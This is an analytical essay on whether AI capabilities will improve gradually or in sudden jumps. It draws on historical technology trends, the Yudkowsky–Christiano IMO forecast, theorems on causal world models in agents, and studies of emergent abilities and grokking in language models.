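AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends (32%), though it has called the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low". Both can be true because many of the trends are very long. The average trend had 0.001 of these jumps per year, which implies about a 1% chance of one in any decade and 10% in any century. AI Impacts also made the "extremely low" remark when it had verified only about five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. After the full study, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. They accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend.

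The 32% probably overstates how common jumps are in technology, because AI Impacts looked where it expected to find them. If its 38 trends were the ones most likely to contain jumps out of 400, and the other 362 had none, the true share would be 12 in 400, or 3%. Nobody knows how many ordinary trends to count alongside the 38, so AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. But it may have missed some jumps, because it examined certain trends for only part of their history.

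The suspicious cases don't give a fair base rate for AI, even though many people suspect that AI is about to jump. People suggested the telegraph as a case after they knew what it had done. A fair base rate would need a list of technologies that people expected to jump before anyone knew the outcome, and this study doesn't provide one.

AI Impacts also found more discontinuities in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in its performance at its main purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including doubtful ones. The six trends in product performance averaged 0.3, and none of those discontinuities was large. By analogy, a jump on one narrow AI benchmark should be less surprising than a jump in how useful AI is overall.

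Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. In image recognition, AlexNet, an important neural network from 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend. That trend covered just two years, so it is weak evidence.

### The argument from human evolution

Humans separated from the other apes recently by evolutionary standards, but only humans have developed physics or sent anything into space. Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, who worked together at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both stress that human brains can learn fields evolution never prepared them for. Bensinger infers that an AI able to reason about messy physical situations in general should likewise become capable in many sciences at about the same time.

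Bensinger therefore gives little weight to the history of other inventions. Most shops don't sell books, he says, but that is no reason to doubt that a bookshop will have the one you want. He thinks we already know that general intelligence can transform the world, so the first steam engine's modest impact is very little evidence about its effects.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for science or technology. It is unclear whether humans were far ahead of earlier hominids in that kind of success. Someone who had bred apes for human-like achievements from the start could probably have produced a somewhat worse human with a chimpanzee-sized brain. If so, the apparent jump happened because evolution was selecting for something else, and AI developers who aim directly at general reasoning should get weak versions of it first.

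This reply depends on what developers select for. If they mostly reward success at familiar tasks, and general causal reasoning arises only as a side effect, their situation is more like evolution's. General causal reasoning could then appear late and unexpectedly.

AI Impacts also doubts that individual humans are much more intelligent than other apes. Language lets people share discoveries and pass them on, so a modest difference in individual intelligence could produce a huge difference in achievement over many generations.

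This view has less clear implications for AI. A language model learns from the written record of human culture, so it already has much of the knowledge humans took thousands of years to accumulate. That removes one reason to expect a similar leap. But AI systems that could learn continually and copy what they learned to one another might accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. Any sudden change would then come when they became able to keep and share discoveries, and might not require a new way of reasoning.

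Some people instead credit our larger brains, and infer that more computing power will bring disproportionate gains in AI. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware is such a good investment, developers will buy it well before they reach AGI. The gains would then come gradually as spending rises. A sudden gain would require some other change first, such as the discovery of an algorithm that used the hardware much more effectively.

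Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, thought AI progress already looked smoother than human evolution. AI systems had passed human ability in one field after another over decades, and learned a lot of mathematics and language with much less computing power than a human brain. Bensinger accepted this as some evidence for gradual progress, but thought it might also show that a system can do many impressive things without general intelligence. Success in more fields won't settle this unless the tasks are unfamiliar to the systems.

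### Do worse versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a worse version of any valuable ability to come first. Inventions usually need a lot of work before they are useful, and the more valuable the goal, the more people are already working on it. The Wright brothers could lead the field with a tiny project because their plane had almost no commercial value. Aircraft had to become much better before they mattered, and an industry grew up as they did. In the same way, an AI that was mediocre at unfamiliar problems should find some paying users, and their money would help fund a better one.

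Christiano accepts that a new approach can improve faster than an old one and overtake it, but he expects it to start out worse, as cars did compared with horses. He guessed that big jumps account for something like 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. The corresponding figure in the AI Impacts study is 16%, but the two aren't really comparable, because the study selected trends likely to contain jumps and counted only jumps equal to a century or more of progress.

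One critic pointed out that early cars had little effect on the horse trade until they were good enough to replace horses. An investor in horses would have felt a sudden change, even though cars had existed for years. This is a fair point, but it is about who was paying attention, since anyone who wanted to measure the early cars could have done so.

Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take a lot of work, but says Christiano's argument also requires partial versions to do much of the same job, so that each round of investment brings a benefit and encourages the next. A nearly complete system may instead be useless if one necessary piece is missing, and adding that piece will then look like a jump. He also doubts that core research gains much from having more than about 50 people, so a crowded industry may not find the piece before a small group does.

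The Atlantic telegraph partly supports both of them. In 1865 the Great Eastern laid more than a thousand miles of cable before the cable snapped and its end was lost at sea. The incomplete cable couldn't carry any message to America, so in this respect Yudkowsky is right. But the first complete cable, in 1858, worked very badly. It took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, a ship was faster. A broader measure of telecommunications, which multiplies the amount of data by the distance it travels, shows no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1840 and 2015.

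AI Impacts also considers whether the first AGI might "start high", with a high score on some new measure, just as the first aeroplane was 40 feet wide and nobody had to build tiny ones first. It thinks AGI is unlikely to start high on any measure that matters, because people would already have been pursuing the same benefit by other means. If a new trait let AGI transform the economy, for example, there should also be a jump in something older, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group knows of no general tendency for important technologies to start high.

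The telegraph fits this reasoning. Ships had been carrying messages faster for centuries, and the telegraph was far faster than any ship from the start. If general causal reasoning arrived suddenly, it should likewise show up in measures such as the rate of scientific discovery, even without a good test of causal reasoning.

Much of the disagreement is about whether general intelligence differs in kind from current AI, as nuclear explosives do from chemical ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used 5% as an illustrative starting chance of a jump. He saw no strong reason to change it for AI because he didn't think brains and neural networks were different kinds of thing. Someone who thinks they are should give the historical base rate much less weight.

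### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would test their disagreement soon. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, compared with 8% on the forecasting site Metaculus. Christiano started at 4%. After looking at past exams, he realized that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he had thought, and he raised his estimate to 8%. He stayed at 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem.

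AI systems came close to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024. Google DeepMind's specialized programs solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, but as Simon Willison notes, people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results from experimental language models. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces OpenAI's announcement, in which OpenAI says its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. OpenAI also said it had used only general-purpose techniques, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

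Yudkowsky had given the higher probability, so he gets the credit, but not very much of it. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, had worked out the amount in advance:

P(gold | Yudkowsky) / P(gold | Christiano) = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

If the forecasts fairly represented their wider views, someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one. The forecasts probably didn't, since both men thought gold was unlikely and neither had spent long on the question. One commenter suggested a ratio of 1.05, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor.

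Christiano had also said that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

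The details of the 2025 contest weaken the evidence further. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. Both models solved the five problems rated 25 or below and failed to solve the sixth, which was rated 50. An earlier Google model had solved a problem rated 30, and the specialized system from 2024 had solved one rated 40. The IMO usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one, so the same models might well have missed gold in another year. Epoch AI was more impressed by the models' reliability, since they got five proofs completely right with one submission each.

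Gold came sooner than Christiano expected, but it doesn't look like a jump. AI had won silver a year earlier, and he had said beforehand that silver or bronze wouldn't surprise him. Even a member of OpenAI's team recalls in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had thought gold in 2025 was really unlikely. Steady progress can surprise people who misjudge its speed. AI has since done much harder mathematics, which is better evidence of what it can do, but the two men made no forecasts about that.

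Yudkowsky had proposed other predictions that were closer to the real dispute. One was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ends, which he thought was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. A long period of useful but imperfect AI should produce such growth, whereas a sudden jump might leave no time for it. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth before 2045, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the end of the world.

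## Does acting well across many tasks require a causal model, and can that model come by degrees?

The historical arguments don't establish what general competence consists of. Mathematicians can ask the narrower question of what an agent must know to do well under a wide enough range of conditions. The answer would apply to systems of any design. If the required knowledge grows steadily with competence, a partial causal model is useful and there is a gradual route to general causal reasoning. If an agent needs a complete model before it does well at all, a jump looks more likely.

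The idea that good control requires a model is old. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", which is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. A controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem, even though it isn't a model of the system in any ordinary sense. Two newer theorems, both from Google DeepMind, are more informative. One concerns agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the other concerns agents that pursue many goals in an unchanging environment.

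### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and gets a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of its surroundings. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible average. Someone then intervenes on the surroundings by forcing a variable to some value, by shifting or flipping it, or by choosing at random among several such changes. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise before deciding. A doctor faces a similar problem when she moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment and must judge their risks without running trials first.

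If the agent has no regret under any of these interventions, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model, both arrows and probabilities, for every variable that affects the payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff fluctuates but not its average.

The factory machine with the idle lamp illustrates how the proof works. Suppose an agent guesses each morning whether the machine will stop that day, and scores one point for a right guess and none for a wrong one. The agent can't see the machine or the lamp, but it knows what the staff have done to them. An observer knows the scoring rule and wants to know how often the machine stops when the staff force the lamp on.

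- If the staff force the lamp on, the agent guesses that the machine will run, because it stops on only 20% of such days.
- If the staff force the machine to stop, the agent of course guesses that it will stop.
- The observer now proposes a lottery. With probability q the staff force the lamp on, and otherwise they force a stop. The observer raises q from 0 to 1 and notes where the guess flips.

The best guess flips when a stop is exactly as likely as not. If p is the unknown chance of a stop with the lamp forced on, then at that point

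q × p + (1 − q) × 1 = 1/2, so p = 1 − 1/(2q)

The agent switches its choice at q = 0.625, from which the observer calculates that p is 0.2. Forcing the lamp off leaves p at 0.2, so the lamp has no effect. Forcing the machine to be hot raises p to 0.8, and forcing it to be cool lowers p to 0.05, so the observer draws an arrow from heat to stops. For the hot days, the lottery has to include forcing the machine to keep running. With more variables, the observer changes one at a time and holds the rest fixed, which separates direct causes from indirect ones.

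An agent that had learned only the correlation would expect a stop on 57% of the days when the staff force the lamp on, so it would guess "stop". That guess would be right 20% of the time, when the other guess would be right 80% of the time. The agent's regret would be 0.6, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

If an observer can rebuild the causal model by watching what the agent chooses, the information must be somewhere in the agent, however the agent works inside. Surprisingly, one kind of decision reveals a lot of the model, including relations between variables that the agent never sees.

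### Rough models and rough competence

Real agents have some regret. In the factory, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could flip anywhere between about q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so the observer's estimate of p could be anything from 0.16 to 0.24. If the regret can be up to 0.1, the range is 0.11 to 0.27. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, when regret is small, the worst possible error in the causal probabilities grows in proportion to it.

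Weak causes are the first that an imperfect agent can miss. If opening a window changes the chance of a stop by two percentage points, an agent with moderate regret may not know about that effect, but it must know about heat, which changes the chance by 75 points. The theorem implies that as an agent improves, it must know about weaker and weaker causes.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when they allowed a regret of 30% of the difference in value between the two possible decisions, the method found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents rather than training them, by calculating the best decision in each environment and choosing at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The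 result shows that an observer can recover causal structure from a fairly weak agent, but not that training would produce such an agent.

They also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions for any payoff that depends on the model's variables. The regret grows in proportion to the model's error, so a rough model supports roughly good decisions. This counts against the view that causal understanding is worthless until it is complete.

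Small jumps can still happen. An agent that learns the lamp is idle goes from 20% to 80% on the days when the staff force it on. Many separate discoveries like this, averaged over thousands of environments, would look like a smooth rise. The average would jump only if one change in the agent produced all the discoveries at once, and the theorem doesn't establish whether such a change exists.

If nothing in the training data settles which of two variables causes the other, no learning method can reliably produce an agent that copes with interventions on both, however large the network. Data from changed conditions can help. For example, if a hospital vaccinates people against a disease and coughs become rarer, then the disease was causing coughs. So a lasting gap in a system's causal reasoning might come from its data, and developers could then perhaps close it by letting the system act and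 see what happens, without inventing a new kind of network.

The theorem assumes low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than anyone could test in the real world. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but they haven't proved how much. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. Coping with unannounced changes is at least as hard, so it requires at least as much causal knowledge, but in practice much of the difficulty is in noticing the change. The theorem doesn't cover changes that add new variables either, so we can learn little from it about how agents form new concepts.

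The result also covers only tasks where the agent's decision can't affect the surroundings that determine its payoff, such as guessing whether a machine will stop. That excludes repairing the machine, along with most of what people want agents to do. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proof.

### Goals that take many steps

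AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent that acts on the world needs a model of it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from an agent's continual interaction with it. Many later systems learned to choose actions without a built-in way to predict the results. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent cannot be general without a model of the world.

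The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with some fixed probability. It can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the largest number of subgoals in any of its sequences. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent stays within the limit set by δ for every goal up to depth n.

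The proof again relies on finding the point where a choice flips. Suppose a restart button works 70% of the time, and an observer wants to estimate that figure from an agent's behaviour. The agent must press the button ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the button works at most k times or that it works more than k times. If k is 2, the best choice is "more than 2", and if k is 9, it is "at most 9". The choice flips when k reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10.

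Ten presses give only a blunt measurement. If the button worked 65% of the time, the best choice would still flip at 7. With 100 presses, it would flip at 65 for one button and 70 for the other, so an agent that chose well in both cases would have to know the difference. This is why longer goals require a more accurate model. (In the proof, N presses make a goal of depth 2N + 1, because the agent has to return to the button each time.)

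If P is the true probability of some transition, an observer can estimate it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 this gives the following limits.

| Depth of goals (n) | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

When the true probability is 0.5, an estimate can't be off by more than 0.5, so any larger figure in the table places no constraint on the model. With δ = 0.1, the bound first becomes informative at a depth of four, where it is 0.43. It then keeps tightening as depth increases, without a sudden drop. The last column shows that an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must still have a fairly accurate model, if it does so on goals with hundreds of steps.

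For long goals and very low failure rates, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n. Making goals a hundred times as long cuts the first term, which comes from the agent's failures, by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a hundred.

An agent's model can have large relative errors for rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 51 could misestimate its probability by up to 0.02, so it could treat the event as impossible or as three times as common as it really is. Even at n = 501, the error could be 0.007. An agent can therefore be very competent in ordinary conditions but have learned almost nothing about unusual ones, where unfamiliar problems often begin.

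### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and they trained ten agents for each length of record. They then estimated the transition probabilities using only the agents' choices between goals.

The average error was lower when agents had more experience and when they were questioned about longer goals. Longer goals helped the well-trained agents much more than the poorly trained ones. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the error fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for goals of depth 200 or more. For agents with 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 200, presumably because these agents had little accurate knowledge to recover.

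Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions. The method still worked, and the average error fell as the agents could handle deeper goals, at roughly the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the result can hold even when the theorem's conditions aren't met, at least in a tiny environment.

But the agents already had explicit world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the researchers recovered those estimates without inspecting the agents' internals. So the experiment doesn't show that a network trained only to act would form such a model. The smooth improvement also isn't much evidence about how neural networks learn. Twenty times as much experience reduced the error at depth 200 by a factor of five, which is close to what you would get from counting how often each transition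 occurs.

Language models' time horizons on METR's tasks have risen a lot, and models that complete longer tasks probably need better models of the software and tools they work with. But the theorem can't convert a time horizon into the accuracy of a world model, because it requires some minimum of success on every goal in a carefully constructed set, and a time horizon is an average over a particular collection of tasks.

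### What an agent can do without

The theorem doesn't hold when goals take only one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose optimally for every such goal, yet its choices won't narrow the possible range of any transition probability (the chance that an action leads to a given outcome). Suppose one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 30%. An optimal agent presses the first, and it would press the same button if the chances were 2% and 1%. It needs to know only which button is better, and not even that if both are equally good.

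High scores on tasks that reward only the immediate result therefore do not prove that an agent has a world model. Skill at one long task does not prove it either, because the proof depends on comparing what an agent does when its goals differ. The chess network's poor play at Horde is at least consistent with this, since it had trained for only one goal.

Richens and colleagues also show that coping with a new environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, the agent might now run the factory and have a button that releases coolant. It knows that pressing the button leaves the machine cool and the lamp dark 90% of the time. The heat and the lamp change together within a single step, so the agent can plan perfectly for any goal involving them without knowing whether heat lights the lamp or the lamp produces heat.

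Then an electrician rewires the lamp so that it is always on. Until now, an agent could achieve its goals every time while believing that the lamp causes overheating, rather than the reverse. After the rewiring, that agent expects the machine to overheat and wastes its coolant.

The agent's world model contained some causal knowledge, since it covered the results of the agent's own actions, but it left out the effects of changes the agent couldn't make. Richens and colleagues haven't worked out exactly how much causal knowledge such agents must have.

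This is probably the most useful result in the two papers for thinking about the three cases. A system could become superhuman at pursuing any goal in a fixed environment and still lack the causal knowledge to handle a modified one. The persistent gap case would look like this from outside. But the theorem doesn't imply that the gap will persist. Training in many different environments would reward a system for learning the causal structure, because no other knowledge would let it do well in all of them. Richens and Everitt note that this incentive doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the structure.

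### Having a model and building one

The theorems are about what an agent must already know to do well without further learning, whereas general causal reasoning also includes finding things out. A good scientist who encounters an unfamiliar machine has no model of it and will perform badly at first, but knows how to develop a model.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a version of the problem closer to this. The agent sees only part of the world's state and isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to infer what it needs from its past observations and actions. Even an agent that could see the full state would need this history, because past results help reveal how the environment works.

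The theorem about goals assumes that the agent sees the whole state, and Richens and colleagues don't know what an agent with a partial view would have to learn about the hidden part. They also discuss environments too complicated to learn in advance. An agent can't guarantee good results on long tasks there, so it will have to learn as it goes, and only as fast as the environment responds to its actions. If they are right, general ability may rise more slowly in fields such as biology than in programming, because cells respond more slowly than a compiler.

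"World model" is also a loose term. Zhu notes that researchers use it for systems as different as video generators and learned simulators, and that some would say a rule for choosing actions implicitly contains one. Richens and colleagues use the term in this last, weak sense. They prove that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that information to plan or could answer a question about it.

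A system can contain a causal model in the theorems' sense without doing any reasoning. Ruthenis's example is a gigantic flowchart that lists the right action for every situation. An observer could query the flowchart, find the points where its choices change, and reconstruct an excellent causal model, so by the theorems' standard the flowchart contains one. The theorems therefore can't settle whether LLMs have a general reasoning mechanism, but they do undermine the claim that a system without such a mechanism must lack causal knowledge.

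### Why sudden learning is still possible

Both theorems relate an agent's competence to the accuracy of its model, but they don't describe how either changes during training. The relationship is smooth, but both could still improve suddenly. If an agent's failure rate on goals of depth 51 fell from 0.9 to 0.1 overnight, the limit on its model's error would drop from 0.32 to 0.11 overnight as well.

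Competence could also jump without any jump in knowledge. An agent might have a good internal model for a long time but plan too poorly for its choices to reflect that model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method could underestimate such an agent. A modest improvement in planning might then give it new abilities across many tasks at once, much as Ruthenis expects from a mechanism that forms early and goes mostly unused.

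The theorem about goals gives a reason to expect bursts of this kind. Its proof uses only a small set of simple either-or goals. An agent that has learned to choose well among those has, in principle, enough information to pursue any goal in the same environment, including goals that never came up in training. Richens and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models sometimes acquire abilities they weren't trained for. This is still a hypothesis, because an agent that has enough information to do something is often far from able to do it.

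An agent can't become reliably good at goals that take many steps, or at coping with interventions, while its knowledge stays poor. If such competence appeared suddenly, the agent must have gained the knowledge either at the same time or earlier. If it gained the knowledge earlier, researchers might be able to find it by examining the network's internal activity before the system's behaviour changed.

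The guarantee can also appear suddenly when the agent's knowledge has barely changed, because it depends on the agent's worst result over all the goals in the set. Suppose an agent does well on 999 kinds of goal, with up to 501 steps each, but always fails on one other kind. Its δ is 1, and the formula places no limit on its error. If it learns the last kind and δ falls to 0.1, the limit for P = 0.5 immediately becomes 0.03. The agent probably had almost all of its knowledge already, since agents in the 20-state experiment gave good estimates despite failing completely at some goals.

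## Do abilities appear suddenly as AI models are trained and scaled?

The theorems leave open whether an agent gains its knowledge gradually, but researchers can check this in real networks. They can test models of different sizes, or test copies of one model saved during training (called checkpoints). Both methods have produced curves that stay flat for a long stretch and then rise sharply. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how many of these jumps reflect a change in the model and how many come from how it is scored.

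### Flat lines that suddenly rise

Language models predict text better as they get larger and train more, and the improvement is so regular that researchers describe it with scaling laws. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that didn't improve this regularly. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

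GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The size at which an ability appears therefore varies between model families, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower it.

A model's failure at a task doesn't necessarily mean that present methods have reached their limit, because a larger model of the same general design may succeed. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it had one example to learn from. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, beat chance when Google scaled it up from 62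 billion to 540 billion parameters.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Steady improvement can look like a jump if the test gives no partial credit. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of 50 | Chance of completing the task |
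|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

If a model's accuracy on each step of a 50-step task rises from 90% to 99%, and its errors are independent, it gets only 4.5 more steps right on average but is more than 100 times as likely to get all 50 right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023) argued that most reported jumps come from how answers are scored. They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers in two ways. When a model had to get every digit right, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, scores improved smoothly.

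Small tests make the problem worse. A model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly has about a 60% chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test, and would then seem to have no ability at all. When Schaeffer and colleagues wrote more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. There were also only four models to compare, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a curve drawn through their scores can hide a lot of gradual progress.

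Wei and colleagues had already noticed that strict scoring could hide steady gains. Multiple-choice scoring can do this too, because it is all-or-nothing. If the probability a model gives the right option rises from 30% to 34%, while the leading wrong option falls from 33% to 32%, the score on that question goes from zero to one. Wei and colleagues had thought scoring couldn't be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities.

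The 92% only describes how people scored the claimed jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only the models whose answers they could get, so some of the other jumps may have been real. Strict scoring is also often the right way to measure usefulness. A customer who needs all 50 steps done correctly gains little from a model that gets 45 right. The rise from 0.5% to 61% would be a sudden change in what that customer can buy, though it isn't evidence that the model has acquired a new mechanism.

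### Jumps that survive better scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers use continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance against pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts text) rather than model size. On two large multiple-choice exams, performance started to rise only once the loss fell below a certain value. This threshold remained with the Brier score, the continuous measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps.

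One of these exams was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model's score on it can jump when the model learns to answer in the required format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomised the last part of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every copy reached roughly 25% or better. Picking letters at random would also score 25%, so much of this jump came from learning the format.

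Training starts from random numbers, and developers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't see how much of the result depends on luck. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, even under a continuous measure of error. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks got larger.

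This can mislead people. Suppose the chance that a model learns the ability is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has about a 75% chance of seeing a clean jump, where every model below some size fails and the rest succeed. Another developer might see an equally clean jump at a different size. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, but there is no threshold size at which the ability becomes possible.

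The addition task did have a true minimum size, though. Some networks began to succeed at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier pieces of text to use. One-layer networks scored perfectly on the number lengths they had trained on but failed on longer numbers. Making them wider never produced the general method, so they are a small example of the persistent gap case. But the minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded, so developers who saw a large model fail would have been wrong to conclude that it was too small to learn.

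A larger network can also learn the wrong rule more consistently. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "The unicorn that can sing does move" becomes "Does the unicorn that can sing move?" The other rule depends on word order. On sentences where the rules disagree, three-layer networks averaged about 70% accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

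### Learning where to look

Researchers have also found what changes inside a network during some of these jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated list of numbers. The probability of the correct answer stayed near zero, then jumped between two checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at a different time in each run, and in some of the smallest models it never came. It usually came earlier in larger models.

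Some attention heads changed at the same moment. Before the leap they spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and afterwards they focused on the particular items needed for copying. When the researchers imposed the post-leap attention patterns of up to 16 heads on the checkpoint from before the leap, this alone recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network was nearly ready but lacked the right attention patterns. Yudkowsky's picture of an almost complete system that needs one more piece is accurate here, at least for a very small skill.

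An artificial task helps explain why the change is so abrupt. A network is given 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and knowing two of the right three doesn't help predict the output, so getting close to the answer doesn't reduce the network's error. The error stayed level for long periods and dropped whenever the network found the right three bits for another output. When the researchers nudged the network's attention towards the right bits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

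This suggests that abilities are most likely to arrive suddenly when partial progress doesn't improve predictions. It is unclear whether general causal reasoning is like that. The results in the previous section suggest that it isn't, because a rough causal model supports roughly good decisions. But finding each cause may be a search in which getting closer helps little until the model finds it. If a model found many causes this way at different times, its overall ability would improve fairly smoothly.

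How hard the search is also depends on the network's design. Baherwani and colleagues found that, on a version of the bit task, a network without attention was about ten times better than a transformer at learning the pattern. A new method could therefore suddenly improve performance on a task that current models learn very slowly.

Some researchers compare these changes to water freezing. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) derives sharp transitions in a simplified mathematical model as the amount of data grows, and finds similar behaviour in BERT, an older language model. It acknowledges that experiments on finite networks can't prove a true mathematical break. As in Kulveit's distinction, they may show only a very steep slope.

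### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out exactly what one such network had learned. Its task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100%.

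The network had learned to add by rotating:

- It places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k.
- It combines the angles of the two numbers, using standard trigonometric formulas, to get the angle for a + b.
- For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

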